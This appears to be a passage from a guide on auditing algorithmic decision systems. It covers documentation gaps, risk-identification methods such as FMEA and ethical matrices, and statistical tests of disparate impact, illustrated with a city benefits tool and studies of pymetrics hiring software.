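The largest of the recent studies, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used software to read the documentation and generate a machine-readable inventory for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Datasets appeared in 39% of the inventories, technical limitations in 17% and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, but the samples and methods differ too much to conclude that nothing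 has improved.

Intended use appeared in none of the 97,940 inventories, which is hard to believe. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The software probably failed to extract some of this content, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. It seems safest to treat their low figures as a measure of what software can extract.

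Among models that are already popular, download counts are a poor guide to documentation. In 2022, the 100 most-downloaded models had fuller model cards than the rest, and 39% of those cards had a limitations section. But among the top 500 in 2026, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the documentation contained, and that who developed the model mattered more.

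These studies suggest that an auditor should expect documentation to contain more information about how a model was built than about the people it works poorly for. None of them sampled the documents that vendors give to benefits offices or employers, which could be better or worse.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to rate disclosure by developers of foundation models, which other companies adapt to many tasks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

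The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline in transparency. The 2025 edition included new companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made the criteria for several indicators stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Gaps in what companies disclose about training data cause the most difficulty for someone auditing a hiring or benefits tool built on one of these models. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This overlap matters because a model trained on test questions will score better on them than on new ones.

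### Checking a document against other evidence

An auditor can break a document into separate claims and look for evidence on each that did not come from the document's author, starting with interviews. According to the city's instructions, a caseworker reviews each flag, so the institute asks several caseworkers, separately, to describe the last flagged file they handled. Caseworkers are less likely to recite the instructions when they describe a specific case. If one describes an hour with the file and another describes a single click, the instructions are not a reliable account of the work.

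The vendor named 6 of the model's 31 variables, and the code that loads the inputs would show the other 25. The institute also needs to know that the code it reads is the code the city runs. Galdon Clavell has auditors check whether each version has a digital signature covering the entire package, which would no longer match if someone had altered a file. If auditors can't get the code, the checklist suggests reverse engineering, or working out a system's rules from its behaviour.

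Auditors can use logs to date changes. If the city's log contains the score and result of every application, the institute can find the lowest score that led to a flag on each day. That score should be 80 or more until last spring, and should soon drop into the 70s after the change. The institute can then date the change without relying on anyone's memory and see which applications the city handled under the old rule.

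The institute can also rerun the version of the tool the vendor supplied on, say, 500 applications drawn at random from last month's log and compare the results with the logged scores. If all 500 match, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the month's scores would differ. (When a random sample contains no mismatches, the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) The log has to include the inputs as they were when each application was scored, because a public record corrected since then could change a score.

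Repeating the vendor's own accuracy test is also worthwhile. If the institute gets 83% again, that shows only that the vendor reported its result correctly, because the repeated test would still use past investigations and a cut-off of 80.

Galdon Clavell suggests doing the optional adversarial audit by interviewing the people who use a system, collecting their data or submitting invented profiles. In the benefits example, applicants' letters about delayed payments might reveal a kind of case that is missing from both the card and the log.

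### Whether documentation becomes a formality

Some evidence supports the common worry that staff will fill in the fields because someone requires it, and that nobody will read the result. Erfan and colleagues found a description in nearly every inventory, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text, although here too the software may be partly responsible. Chae and colleagues criticize safety sections that warn of harmful content without explaining how anyone tested for it. Galdon Clavell observes that legal teams often write data protection impact assessments without the access or skills to assess the technical work.

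Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading cards any time soon. They saw third-party audits as one of several tools that should accompany model cards.

Basic documentation is quick enough to write that effort is a weak excuse for leaving it out. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and the study reports a moderate rise in downloads. Impact rates take longer to document because someone has to measure them first.

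Automation may help with some entries. Liang and colleagues found that model-building software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections in their sample, and they welcomed this. A figure that software records during training is probably more reliable than a sentence someone writes afterwards, but a person still has to explain decisions such as why a city moved a cut-off.

Even a poor document is useful to an auditor, because a missing entry is itself a finding. If the city cannot produce error rates for a cut-off of 70, the institute can report that the city has delayed people's payments since last spring without evidence of how often the tool is wrong. That finding concerns the city's diligence, and someone would still have to measure whether the tool treats group B worse.

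Penalizing gaps in the documentation works only if the auditor treats a vague sentence much like a blank. Otherwise, the auditee can fill the gaps with boilerplate. Mamirov and colleagues grade each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent, and an auditor could do the same. For example, "A caseworker reviews each flag" would be graded as mentioned only until the city added how many flags its caseworkers had rejected, and why.

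## How are risks identified before anything is measured?

The research institute auditing the benefits tool cannot test everything. If it divided applicants by five characteristics, such as age, sex and ethnicity, with three categories for each, it would have 243 subgroups, with an average of 41 of the year's 10,000 applications in each. Checking every subgroup with a statistical test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty would produce about 12 false alarms, even if the tool treated everyone alike. The institute therefore needs reasons to look at particular groups and errors, which it finds by working out whom the tool could harm, and how, before it measures anything.

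If an auditor overlooks a risk at this stage, nobody is likely to measure it later, because nobody will have collected the data. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on four years of assessing algorithms for clients of the consultancy BABL AI. They argue that auditors should use the risk assessment to decide which groups to compare, which error rates to use and what test data to gather. For example, software that ranks job applicants can shut qualified people out of interviews if it misses many good candidates. It can also recommend many bad ones, which matters most for jobs such as medicine, where a poor hire can hurt others. School names and hobbies on a résumé can also reveal race or class, and an auditor who knows this can check whether they affect the ranking.

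### From the world to the data and back

Two tools can show the same disparity for different reasons. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a medical model that misses more heart attacks in women than in men because its data includes too few women who had them. Adding records of such women improves the model. They also imagine a model for choosing laboratory technicians that disadvantages women. Adding more women to its data changes nothing, because the model learned from human ratings of candidates and the new ratings carry the same prejudice.

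Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm. Historical bias can arise even when data are measured perfectly, because the world they describe may be unjust. Representation bias arises when the data contain too little of part of the population. Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters, or works differently for different groups. An earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), defines three more. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones, evaluation bias from unsuitable test data or performance measures, and deployment bias from using or interpreting a system inappropriately. The seventh is learning bias, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises as modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.

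The European checklist divides the same ground into eight "moments of bias", the steps at which information passes from one form to another. An auditor can go through them with the system map in hand and ask at each step what might get lost or distorted. For the benefits tool, the answers might look like this:

| Moment | Possible problem with the benefits tool | Nearest source in Suresh and Guttag |
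|---|---|---|
| **World to data** | Past job discrimination left more of group B in irregular work, so their incomes change more often and their claims are more often out of date | Historical bias |
| **Data to population** | The files date from before the city opened the scheme to people in shared housing | Representation bias |
| **Population to sample** | Only investigated applications entered the training data, and some investigations began with tip-offs | Representation bias |
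| **Sample to variables and values** | "Record consistency" treats a name spelled in two ways as a warning sign | Measurement bias |
| **Variables and values to patterns** | The model learns from salaried applicants that a changing income is suspicious, and applies this to seasonal workers | Aggregation bias |
| **Patterns to predictions** | The vendor measured accuracy on past investigations, which differ from ordinary applications | Evaluation bias |
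| **Predictions to decisions** | A caseworker reads a score of 72 as a 72% chance of an overstated claim, although only 25% of flags are right | Deployment bias |
| **Decisions to world** | Investigations of group B produce more findings about group B, which train the next version | No separate source |

These examples are one reading of the checklist, which lists 17 sources of bias but doesn't define them. Some of these sources have no counterpart in Suresh and Guttag, such as "techno-solutionist bias", presumably the assumption that a problem needs a technical solution. The vocabulary also differs. Galdon Clavell uses "learning bias" to mean that a system picks up new variables and labels from its data without human control. An audit report should therefore describe how a bias arises and not rely on its name.

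The checklist's last step, from decisions back to the world, is a useful addition. Suresh and Guttag do recognise the loop, but they discuss it under measurement bias. In their example, a company monitors one factory more closely than the others, finds more errors there, and takes this as grounds for monitoring it even more. The benefits tool's training labels have the same weakness. (An American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs in place of their needs had a related fault.)

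Going through all eight steps takes time, and Galdon Clavell concedes that an inspector may not be able to complete them all. But according to the checklist, most studies of bias have concentrated on historical and aggregation bias, and an auditor who did the same would miss other problems, such as a caseworker misreading a score.

### The ethical matrix

O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, starts with an ethical matrix, a table with stakeholders in the rows and their concerns in the columns. ORCAA adapted the matrix from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham and explains the method in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The auditor describes the system in plain words to representatives of each group and asks how it could fail or benefit them. If members of a group have different worries,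 the auditor splits the group into separate rows.

The auditor then colours each cell. Red means that the stakeholder could suffer grave harm or that the system would break a hard constraint such as a law. Yellow means some ethical worry, and green means none. The choice depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. The institute's matrix might look like this, although a real one would have to come from interviews:

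| | A wrong flag delays payment | The tool misses an overstated claim | A mismatched spelling raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants in group A** | Red: six weeks without rent money | Green | Yellow: affects a few |
| **Applicants in group B** | Red: six weeks without rent money | Green | Red: affects many |
| **Caseworkers** | Yellow: wasted hours | Yellow: managers may blame them | Yellow: hours spent on spelling |
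| **Landlords** | Yellow: late rent | Green | Green |
| **The city** | Yellow: complaints | Yellow: lost money | Red: possible breach of discrimination law |

The institute would turn each red cell into a test. For wrong flags, it would measure the false positive rate in each group and check how many flagged applicants fell behind on rent. For spelling, it could rescore group B's flagged applications with names spelled consistently and count how many flags disappear. The slides in the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) add practical questions for each test: what data it needs, who will do the measuring and what target the tool should meet.

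Sometimes a law determines much of the table. ORCAA helped Colorado's insurance regulator implement a 2021 statute against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. The protected characteristics in the statute became the rows, and the concerns followed the stages of insurance from marketing to claims. The regulator still had to choose where to begin, and it chose race and ethnicity in underwriting, the decision about whom to insure and at what price.

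ORCAA also applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot that an American eating-disorder charity withdrew in 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. It marks two cells red, one for toxic advice to users with eating disorders and one for the loss of public trust in the charity. ORCAA writes that an audit with its methods could have avoided the failure. That may be true, but ORCAA made this matrix as a thought experiment, without interviews, and already knew how the chatbot had failed.

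The colours help people discuss priorities but are not suitable for counting. For example, if the institute split group B into men and women, the table would gain two red cells without any change in the tool.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part to identify how each part could go wrong. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants, and SMACTR's auditors begin an FMEA during mapping. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. The analyst lists a system's functions, or the steps of a process, and the ways each could fail. For each failure, the analyst describes the effect, the cause and how someone might notice it. The analyst then scores severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 each and multiplies the three scores to get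 a risk priority number, which determines what to deal with first.

The detection score has to be higher for failures that are harder to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of detection, rising from least to most likely. Taken literally, that would rank failures higher when they are easier to detect.

Here are three failures the institute might score:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
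|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels record who was investigated, not who erred | 8 | 7 | 6 | 336 |
| The online form times out on phones | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| The software loses a payment order and a family is evicted | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The labels score 8 for severity because they affect every application, and 7 for likelihood because the institute knows that tip-offs prompted some investigations. They score 6 for detection because the vendor's accuracy test uses the same labels and so can't reveal the problem, though checking randomly chosen files could. The form sometimes makes people start again, which is a nuisance, and the server log would show the abandoned sessions.

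The labels scored 336 and the form 40, so it makes sense to look at the labels first. This does not mean the labels are 8.4 times as dangerous, because both numbers come from multiplying scores that only rank risks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying the scores assumes it is twice as bad, which nobody has established.

Risks that differ in important ways can also have the same product. The slow form and the eviction both come to 40, as do 19 other combinations of scores, but few people would give the two the same priority. Multiplying the scores also magnifies small disagreements between analysts. If a second analyst scored the labels one point lower on each scale, the product would fall from 336 to 210, and one point higher on each would raise it to 504.

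Instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, some methods plot them on a grid, which avoids false precision but still involves a judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a grid in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that rates a risk of the highest severity as very high even if it is unlikely. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid that rates a critical but rare hazard as medium. The eviction could therefore be urgent on one grid and ordinary on the other. The EDPS declines to rank the risks in its guidance because it considers likelihood and severity too dependent on the setting.

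It seems best to publish the separate scores with the reasons for them, and to examine anything with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product of the scores. Later measurement may not settle the likelihoods either. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 common fairness metrics and studies that used them in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Most described how severe a consequence was but did not properly describe the uncertainty about whether it would occur or about the severity estimate.

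Language models can speed up the paperwork and suggest failures that an analyst has not thought of. But they score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), so a person has to check the results.

### When no part has failed

Harm can also occur when every part works as its designers intended. Analysts can look for this kind of hazard with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method from safety engineering. The analyst first asks what each stakeholder could lose, then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on something and receives feedback from it. For each action, the analyst considers what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it wrongly or took it at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could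 happen.

In the benefits office, a caseworker controls payments by releasing or holding them. Releasing a correct claim in the sixth week is the right action, but it comes too late if the rent was due in the second. A manager controls the cut-off for flagging claims. If the manager sees a weekly count of flags but never learns how many were wrong, lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 looks like a success because the count rises. FMEA could miss this problem because it examines one function at a time, and here the model has calculated its scores correctly and the caseworkers have followed their instructions. A diagram of the control loops would show that the manager gets no feedback about wrong flags.

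### How well the techniques work

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies in the summer of 2022 and introduced them to FMEA and STPA. The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods could bring order to a haphazard process, but they also had doubts. FMEA does not prompt the analyst to consider how people interact with the system, and the practitioners wanted it to cover who suffers each effect. Several struggled with the idea of scoring likelihood, and one said it was impossible to know whether some social harms were 10% or 90% likely.

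The practitioners had no expertise in safety engineering and gave their first impressions after introductions of about five minutes each, which used examples from outside AI, such as a car tyre. The interviews show that the methods appeal to people, but not that the methods find the right risks. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier study of eight practitioners that reached a less favourable conclusion, that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

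Broccia and colleagues' 2026 study provides more direct evidence, because two analysts examined the same material separately. It adapts an older form of hazard analysis to fairness and applies it to recruitment at a machinery company and a university. At the company, the analysts found 15 hazards between them, including hiring internal candidates without comparing them with outsiders, and reviewers getting tired as they read through many CVs. Both analysts found 7 of these hazards, one alone found 2 and the other alone found 6. At the university, they found 14 hazards, of which both found 6, one alone found 3 and the other alone found 5.

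A single analyst would have listed 9 or 13 hazards at the company, and 9 or 11 at the university. After discussion, the analysts kept every hazard that only one of them had found, so their lists differed mostly because each had overlooked hazards, not because they disagreed. The overlap between their lists also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, using the method biologists use to estimate fish populations from two catches. Multiplying the two analysts' totals and dividing by the number of shared hazards gives about 17 for each organisation, two or three more than the two found between them. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, whereas two people with similar training are likely to miss the same obscure ones.

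The study did not check whether the hazards had harmed anyone. Three staff members from the two organisations judged the hazards relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate. In an earlier trial with twelve academics, participants found the method clear but considered the scores for impact and likelihood subjective. One asked how analysts could detect biases they did not know about. The easiest lesson for an auditor to apply is to have at least two people list hazards separately before comparing their lists.

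Hasan and colleagues also recommend separating the work of identifying risks from that of ranking them. They first collect possible harms as widely as they can from research, news reports and interviews, without judging how serious they are. This makes people less likely to dismiss an unfamiliar harm before examining it. To rank them, they group the harms by the feature that causes each one and ask whether the system needs that feature. If the benefits model works nearly as well without "record consistency", the city can drop that feature and remove the spelling risk.

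They also compare each risk with the closest alternative that doesn't use AI. For the city, the alternative might be caseworkers choosing whom to investigate, partly on tip-offs, which could be worse for group B than the tool. A risk can still be significant when AI causes less harm overall. Self-driving cars might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but Hasan and colleagues would still treat the risk as significant if the remaining injuries fell more heavily on people of colour.

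The argument for separating risk assessment from testing is sensible, but it rests on the consultants' experience, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing real cases. After the risk assessment, the consultants agree on the tests with the client and then fix the scope. Neither side can then drop an awkward test, but a risk discovered during testing may have to wait for another audit.

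### What affected people add

Under most methods, the auditor consults the people a system affects. The main reason, given by Raji and colleagues, is that developers build assumptions into a system without noticing them, and people from marginalised groups often have the experience to spot them. Hasan and colleagues report that interviews with job applicants can reveal harms that are not obvious to others. An applicant for housing support, for example, would know whether a landlord accepts a letter from the city in place of the rent.

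In practice, consultation is often left out. The practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' study wanted to involve communities, but did so only when resources allowed. One described the resources needed to find the right people, explain the project to them and help them think about its risks. Broccia and colleagues spoke to personnel managers but not job applicants, so their lists may lack hazards that only applicants would see.

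None of these studies compares a list of risks drawn up with affected people against one drawn up without them, so they can't show how much consultation adds. An auditor could gather some evidence with almost no extra work by recording who raised each risk. The institute would write its own list first, then interview caseworkers, then tenants, and note what each round added, such as the spelling problem a caseworker raised. If the tenants added nothing, the institute should check whom it had invited before concluding that the list was complete, since tenants' groups may have few members who apply in a second language.

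## How are differences in outcomes between groups measured?

After the risk identification stage, the research institute wants to know whether the benefits tool flags members of group B more often than other applicants. It needs to know only which group each applicant belongs to and whether the tool flagged them. It doesn't need to know whose claims were overstated, so it can start with the city's existing records. Fairness measures that compare outcomes in this way are the most common kind in hiring, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

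### Risk difference and impact ratio

The risk difference is one group's selection rate minus another's. The tool leaves 80% of group A and 60% of group B unflagged, so the risk difference is 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 60 / 80 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny, so the institute would report this gap. The rule comes from the 1978 hiring guidelines, which the EEOC has moved to withdraw, but auditors can calculate the ratio even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

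The same gap can look large by one measure and small by the other. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the impact ratio is 0.5, but the risk difference is only one percentage point. If a bank approves 98% of one group's loan applications and 79% of another's, the risk difference is 19 percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. A report should therefore give both measures, along with the selection rates.

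The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose the tool flagged 5% of group A and 15% of group B at the old cut-off of 80. The selection rates would be 95% and 85%, and the ratio would be 0.89, well above 0.8, even though the tool flagged group B three times as often. The risk difference would be 10 points whichever outcome is counted. A tool that flags only a small share of people for bad treatment will nearly always satisfy the four-fifths rule, so the institute should also compare the flag rates.

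### Whether chance could explain the gap

Two groups' selection rates will usually differ a little by luck. Auditors commonly check for this with a two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the underlying rates were the same, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty. For the benefits tool, p is 76% and z is about 18.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

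*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows US guidance in using the term "adverse impact" only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Requiring both excludes gaps that could easily be due to chance and gaps that are statistically significant but small. If a job has 10 applicants from each group and the employer selects 8 from one and 6 from the other, the ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.0, and one different decision in each group would have closed the gap. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would consider the gap serious.

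When a job has few applicants, the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that the groups' selection rates are equal. If the observed rates are 80% and 60%, z reaches 1.96 only once each group has about 41 applicants. Even then, a tool whose long-run rates were 80% and 60% would produce a significant result only about half the time, because the observed rates vary from one batch of applicants to the next.

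A significant result does not prove that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the test checks only whether the gap differs from zero. With 100 applicants in each group and rates of 80% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. This interval includes 0.8, so the auditor can be fairly sure that there is a gap but less sure that it breaches the four-fifths rule.

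### Testing many jobs at once

Testing many jobs can produce false alarms, just as testing many subgroups can. Tests of 772 fair jobs would produce about 39 false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant.

For each job, the auditor first calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had the same underlying rate. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests and a limit of 5%, the threshold for the p-value ranked k is 0.05 × k / m. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

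Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The last p-value within its limit is 0.028, so the auditor reports three jobs. Without the correction, the job with a p-value of 0.045 would also have counted.

The correction also removes some real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. It seems sensible to publish both the corrected and uncorrected counts, and to use the longer, uncorrected list to decide which jobs to examine further.

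### How pooling hides bias

Auditors also have to decide which decisions to analyse together. Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z (size of gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warehouse job** | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| **Finance job** | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
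| **Both jobs pooled** | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

The selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The pooled figures show no gap because women are selected at a lower rate than men for the warehouse job and at a higher rate for the finance job. Women rejected for the warehouse job gain nothing from the higher rate in a finance job they didn't apply for.

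Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap even if the software never favours women. Suppose the software assesses 100 men and 100 women for each of ten jobs. It selects 60 men and 60 women for each of the first nine jobs, and 60 men and 30 women for the tenth. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95.

Pooling jobs can also produce a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose the software selects 80% of both men and women for a warehouse job, and 20% of both for a finance job. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the warehouse job, and 20 men and 80 women apply for the finance job, the software selects 68 of the 100 men and 32 of the 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.47. An auditor who saw only the totals would conclude that the software favours men, although the difference comes entirely from who applied for which job.

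### Three studies of one hiring tool

Three studies of hiring software made by the company pymetrics reached conclusions that seem to conflict, which shows how much these choices matter. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of other people in its database. The model scores each applicant, and employers typically reject those it does not recommend.

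In the summer of 2020, researchers from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' product with the company's help. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. When pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit, other researchers responded with an open letter.

The auditors checked whether the code correctly tested models against the four-fifths rule and whether any model used race or sex as an input. They also checked whether a client could get a biased model past the tests by supplying bad data, whether staff could release one by mistake or on purpose, and whether pymetrics' data cleaning undermined the tests.

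The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received source code, internal documents and eight of the notebooks in which the company's data scientists build models. One notebook was a blank template, and only one came with its data. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors did not reveal their tests in advance. They could publish unfavourable results, but first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem.

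The code worked as pymetrics had described. The models did not use demographic data as inputs, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the client's data. But a data scientist could upload an untested model, because the production system did not repeat the tests. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. Some groups had more missing game results than others, but the method of filling these gaps made little difference to the impact ratios.

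All these tests took place before deployment, on a sample that typically included more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each group. Wilson and colleagues did not test how the models treated the people who later applied for the jobs. pymetrics told them that it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The audit did not cover this retesting or whether the games predict success at work.

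pymetrics' own researchers used data on real applicants, averaging the impact ratios of 60 models that 26 North American employers had used to screen about 400,000 candidates. The average was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers did not report a ratio for Asian candidates.

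The ratios for Black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8, despite the reassuring average.

Bommasani and colleagues studied outcomes position by position, using pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3,372,132 people submitted these applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

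The pooled applications showed no adverse impact. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90.

Analysing each position separately gave a different result. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had adverse impact on them before the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 82 (10.62%) after it. Those 82 positions received 39,986 (25.87%) of the applications submitted by Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications.

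The 25.87% figure is the share of applications that went to affected positions, including many that the models recommended. To estimate how many outcomes the gaps changed, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more applications the models would have recommended if they had recommended every group in those positions at the rate of the most-selected group. The models would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

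The affected positions were also unusually large, with an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants each. This may be partly because the same gap reaches statistical significance more easily in a large position than in a small one. Some smaller positions may have had equally wide gaps that the test could not distinguish from chance.

Even pooling by type of occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. The only exception was architecture and engineering, where the average impact ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants, based on only 8 positions, and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on only 10.

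Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, as saying that its results roughly resembled those of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The published counts suggest that such large reversals were rare. If they had been common, many positions should have had adverse impact on White applicants, but only 4 of 877 did. More likely, pooling mainly combined positions with wide gaps and positions with narrow ones.

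### Why each study could be right

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the dispute as being about the question pymetrics asked rather than its arithmetic. The cooperative audit examined whether the company tested its models as it said it did, while the company's researchers examined whether the models selected groups at similar rates on average. Neither result rules out wide gaps between groups in particular jobs.

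A model can pass on a balanced sample of past players and still fail on the people who apply for a particular job. For instance, if many of a job's White applicants are former interns who resemble the current staff, the model may favour them, and the balanced sample could not reveal this. pymetrics used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so each model scored about three different groups of applicants on average.

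The company said it retested models on real applicants, but this is harder to reconcile with the 82 affected positions. Perhaps it retested them too late or pooled the results of several positions, but none of the three studies examined the retests. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

US guidelines call for assessing discrimination one job at a time, so an employer deciding whether to use the product should give the most weight to the results for individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that all auditors assess each job separately, although New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to have them pool data from different jobs and employers.

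Their own study has gaps too. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported one. They expect this led them to underestimate adverse impact. It is also unclear how many of the positions US law covers, because the most common city in the data is London and more than half the applicants have no recorded country.

### Narrower groups and different cut-offs

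A tool can have equal selection rates by sex and by race but very different rates for combinations of the two. Suppose it selects 70 of 100 White men, 30 of 100 White women, 30 of 100 Black men and 70 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants, so an auditor who didn't check the combinations would find no disparity.

Wilson and colleagues agreed with pymetrics not to check these groups, because the EEOC did not treat them as protected. The company had been interested in checking them, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard not in the regulations might have exposed it to a legal challenge.

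Bommasani and colleagues checked combinations of race and sex. When they compared applicants by sex alone, they found adverse impact on women in 1.75% of positions and on men in 0.10%. When they split each racial group by sex, 43.84% of Black women's applications and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group, compared with 25.87% when Black applicants were treated as one group.

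Some of this increase may result simply from having more groups. The impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected one, and the highest of eight rates tends to be higher than the highest of four. Even the average ratios for White applicants fell, from 0.96 for the whole group to 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men.

When groups are small, chance alone can produce a large gap between the highest and lowest selection rates. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants in the long run, and each group has 50 applicants. With two groups, chance will typically produce rates of about 54% and 46%, a ratio of 0.85. With eight groups, the highest and lowest rates will typically be about 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67 with a z-score of 2.0. An auditor who tested only those two groups would report adverse impact about half the time. Correcting for the number of positions doesn't solve this,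 because the problem arises within each position. The auditor can avoid it by choosing the comparison group in advance, or by first testing whether the rates of all eight groups differ more than chance would explain.

The tool's cut-off also affects the impact ratio. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If 50% of the higher-scoring group passes, 42% of the other group will pass, a ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only 30% of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio falls to 0.78, and at 10% it falls to 0.69. The same model can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at one employer and breach it at a more selective one.

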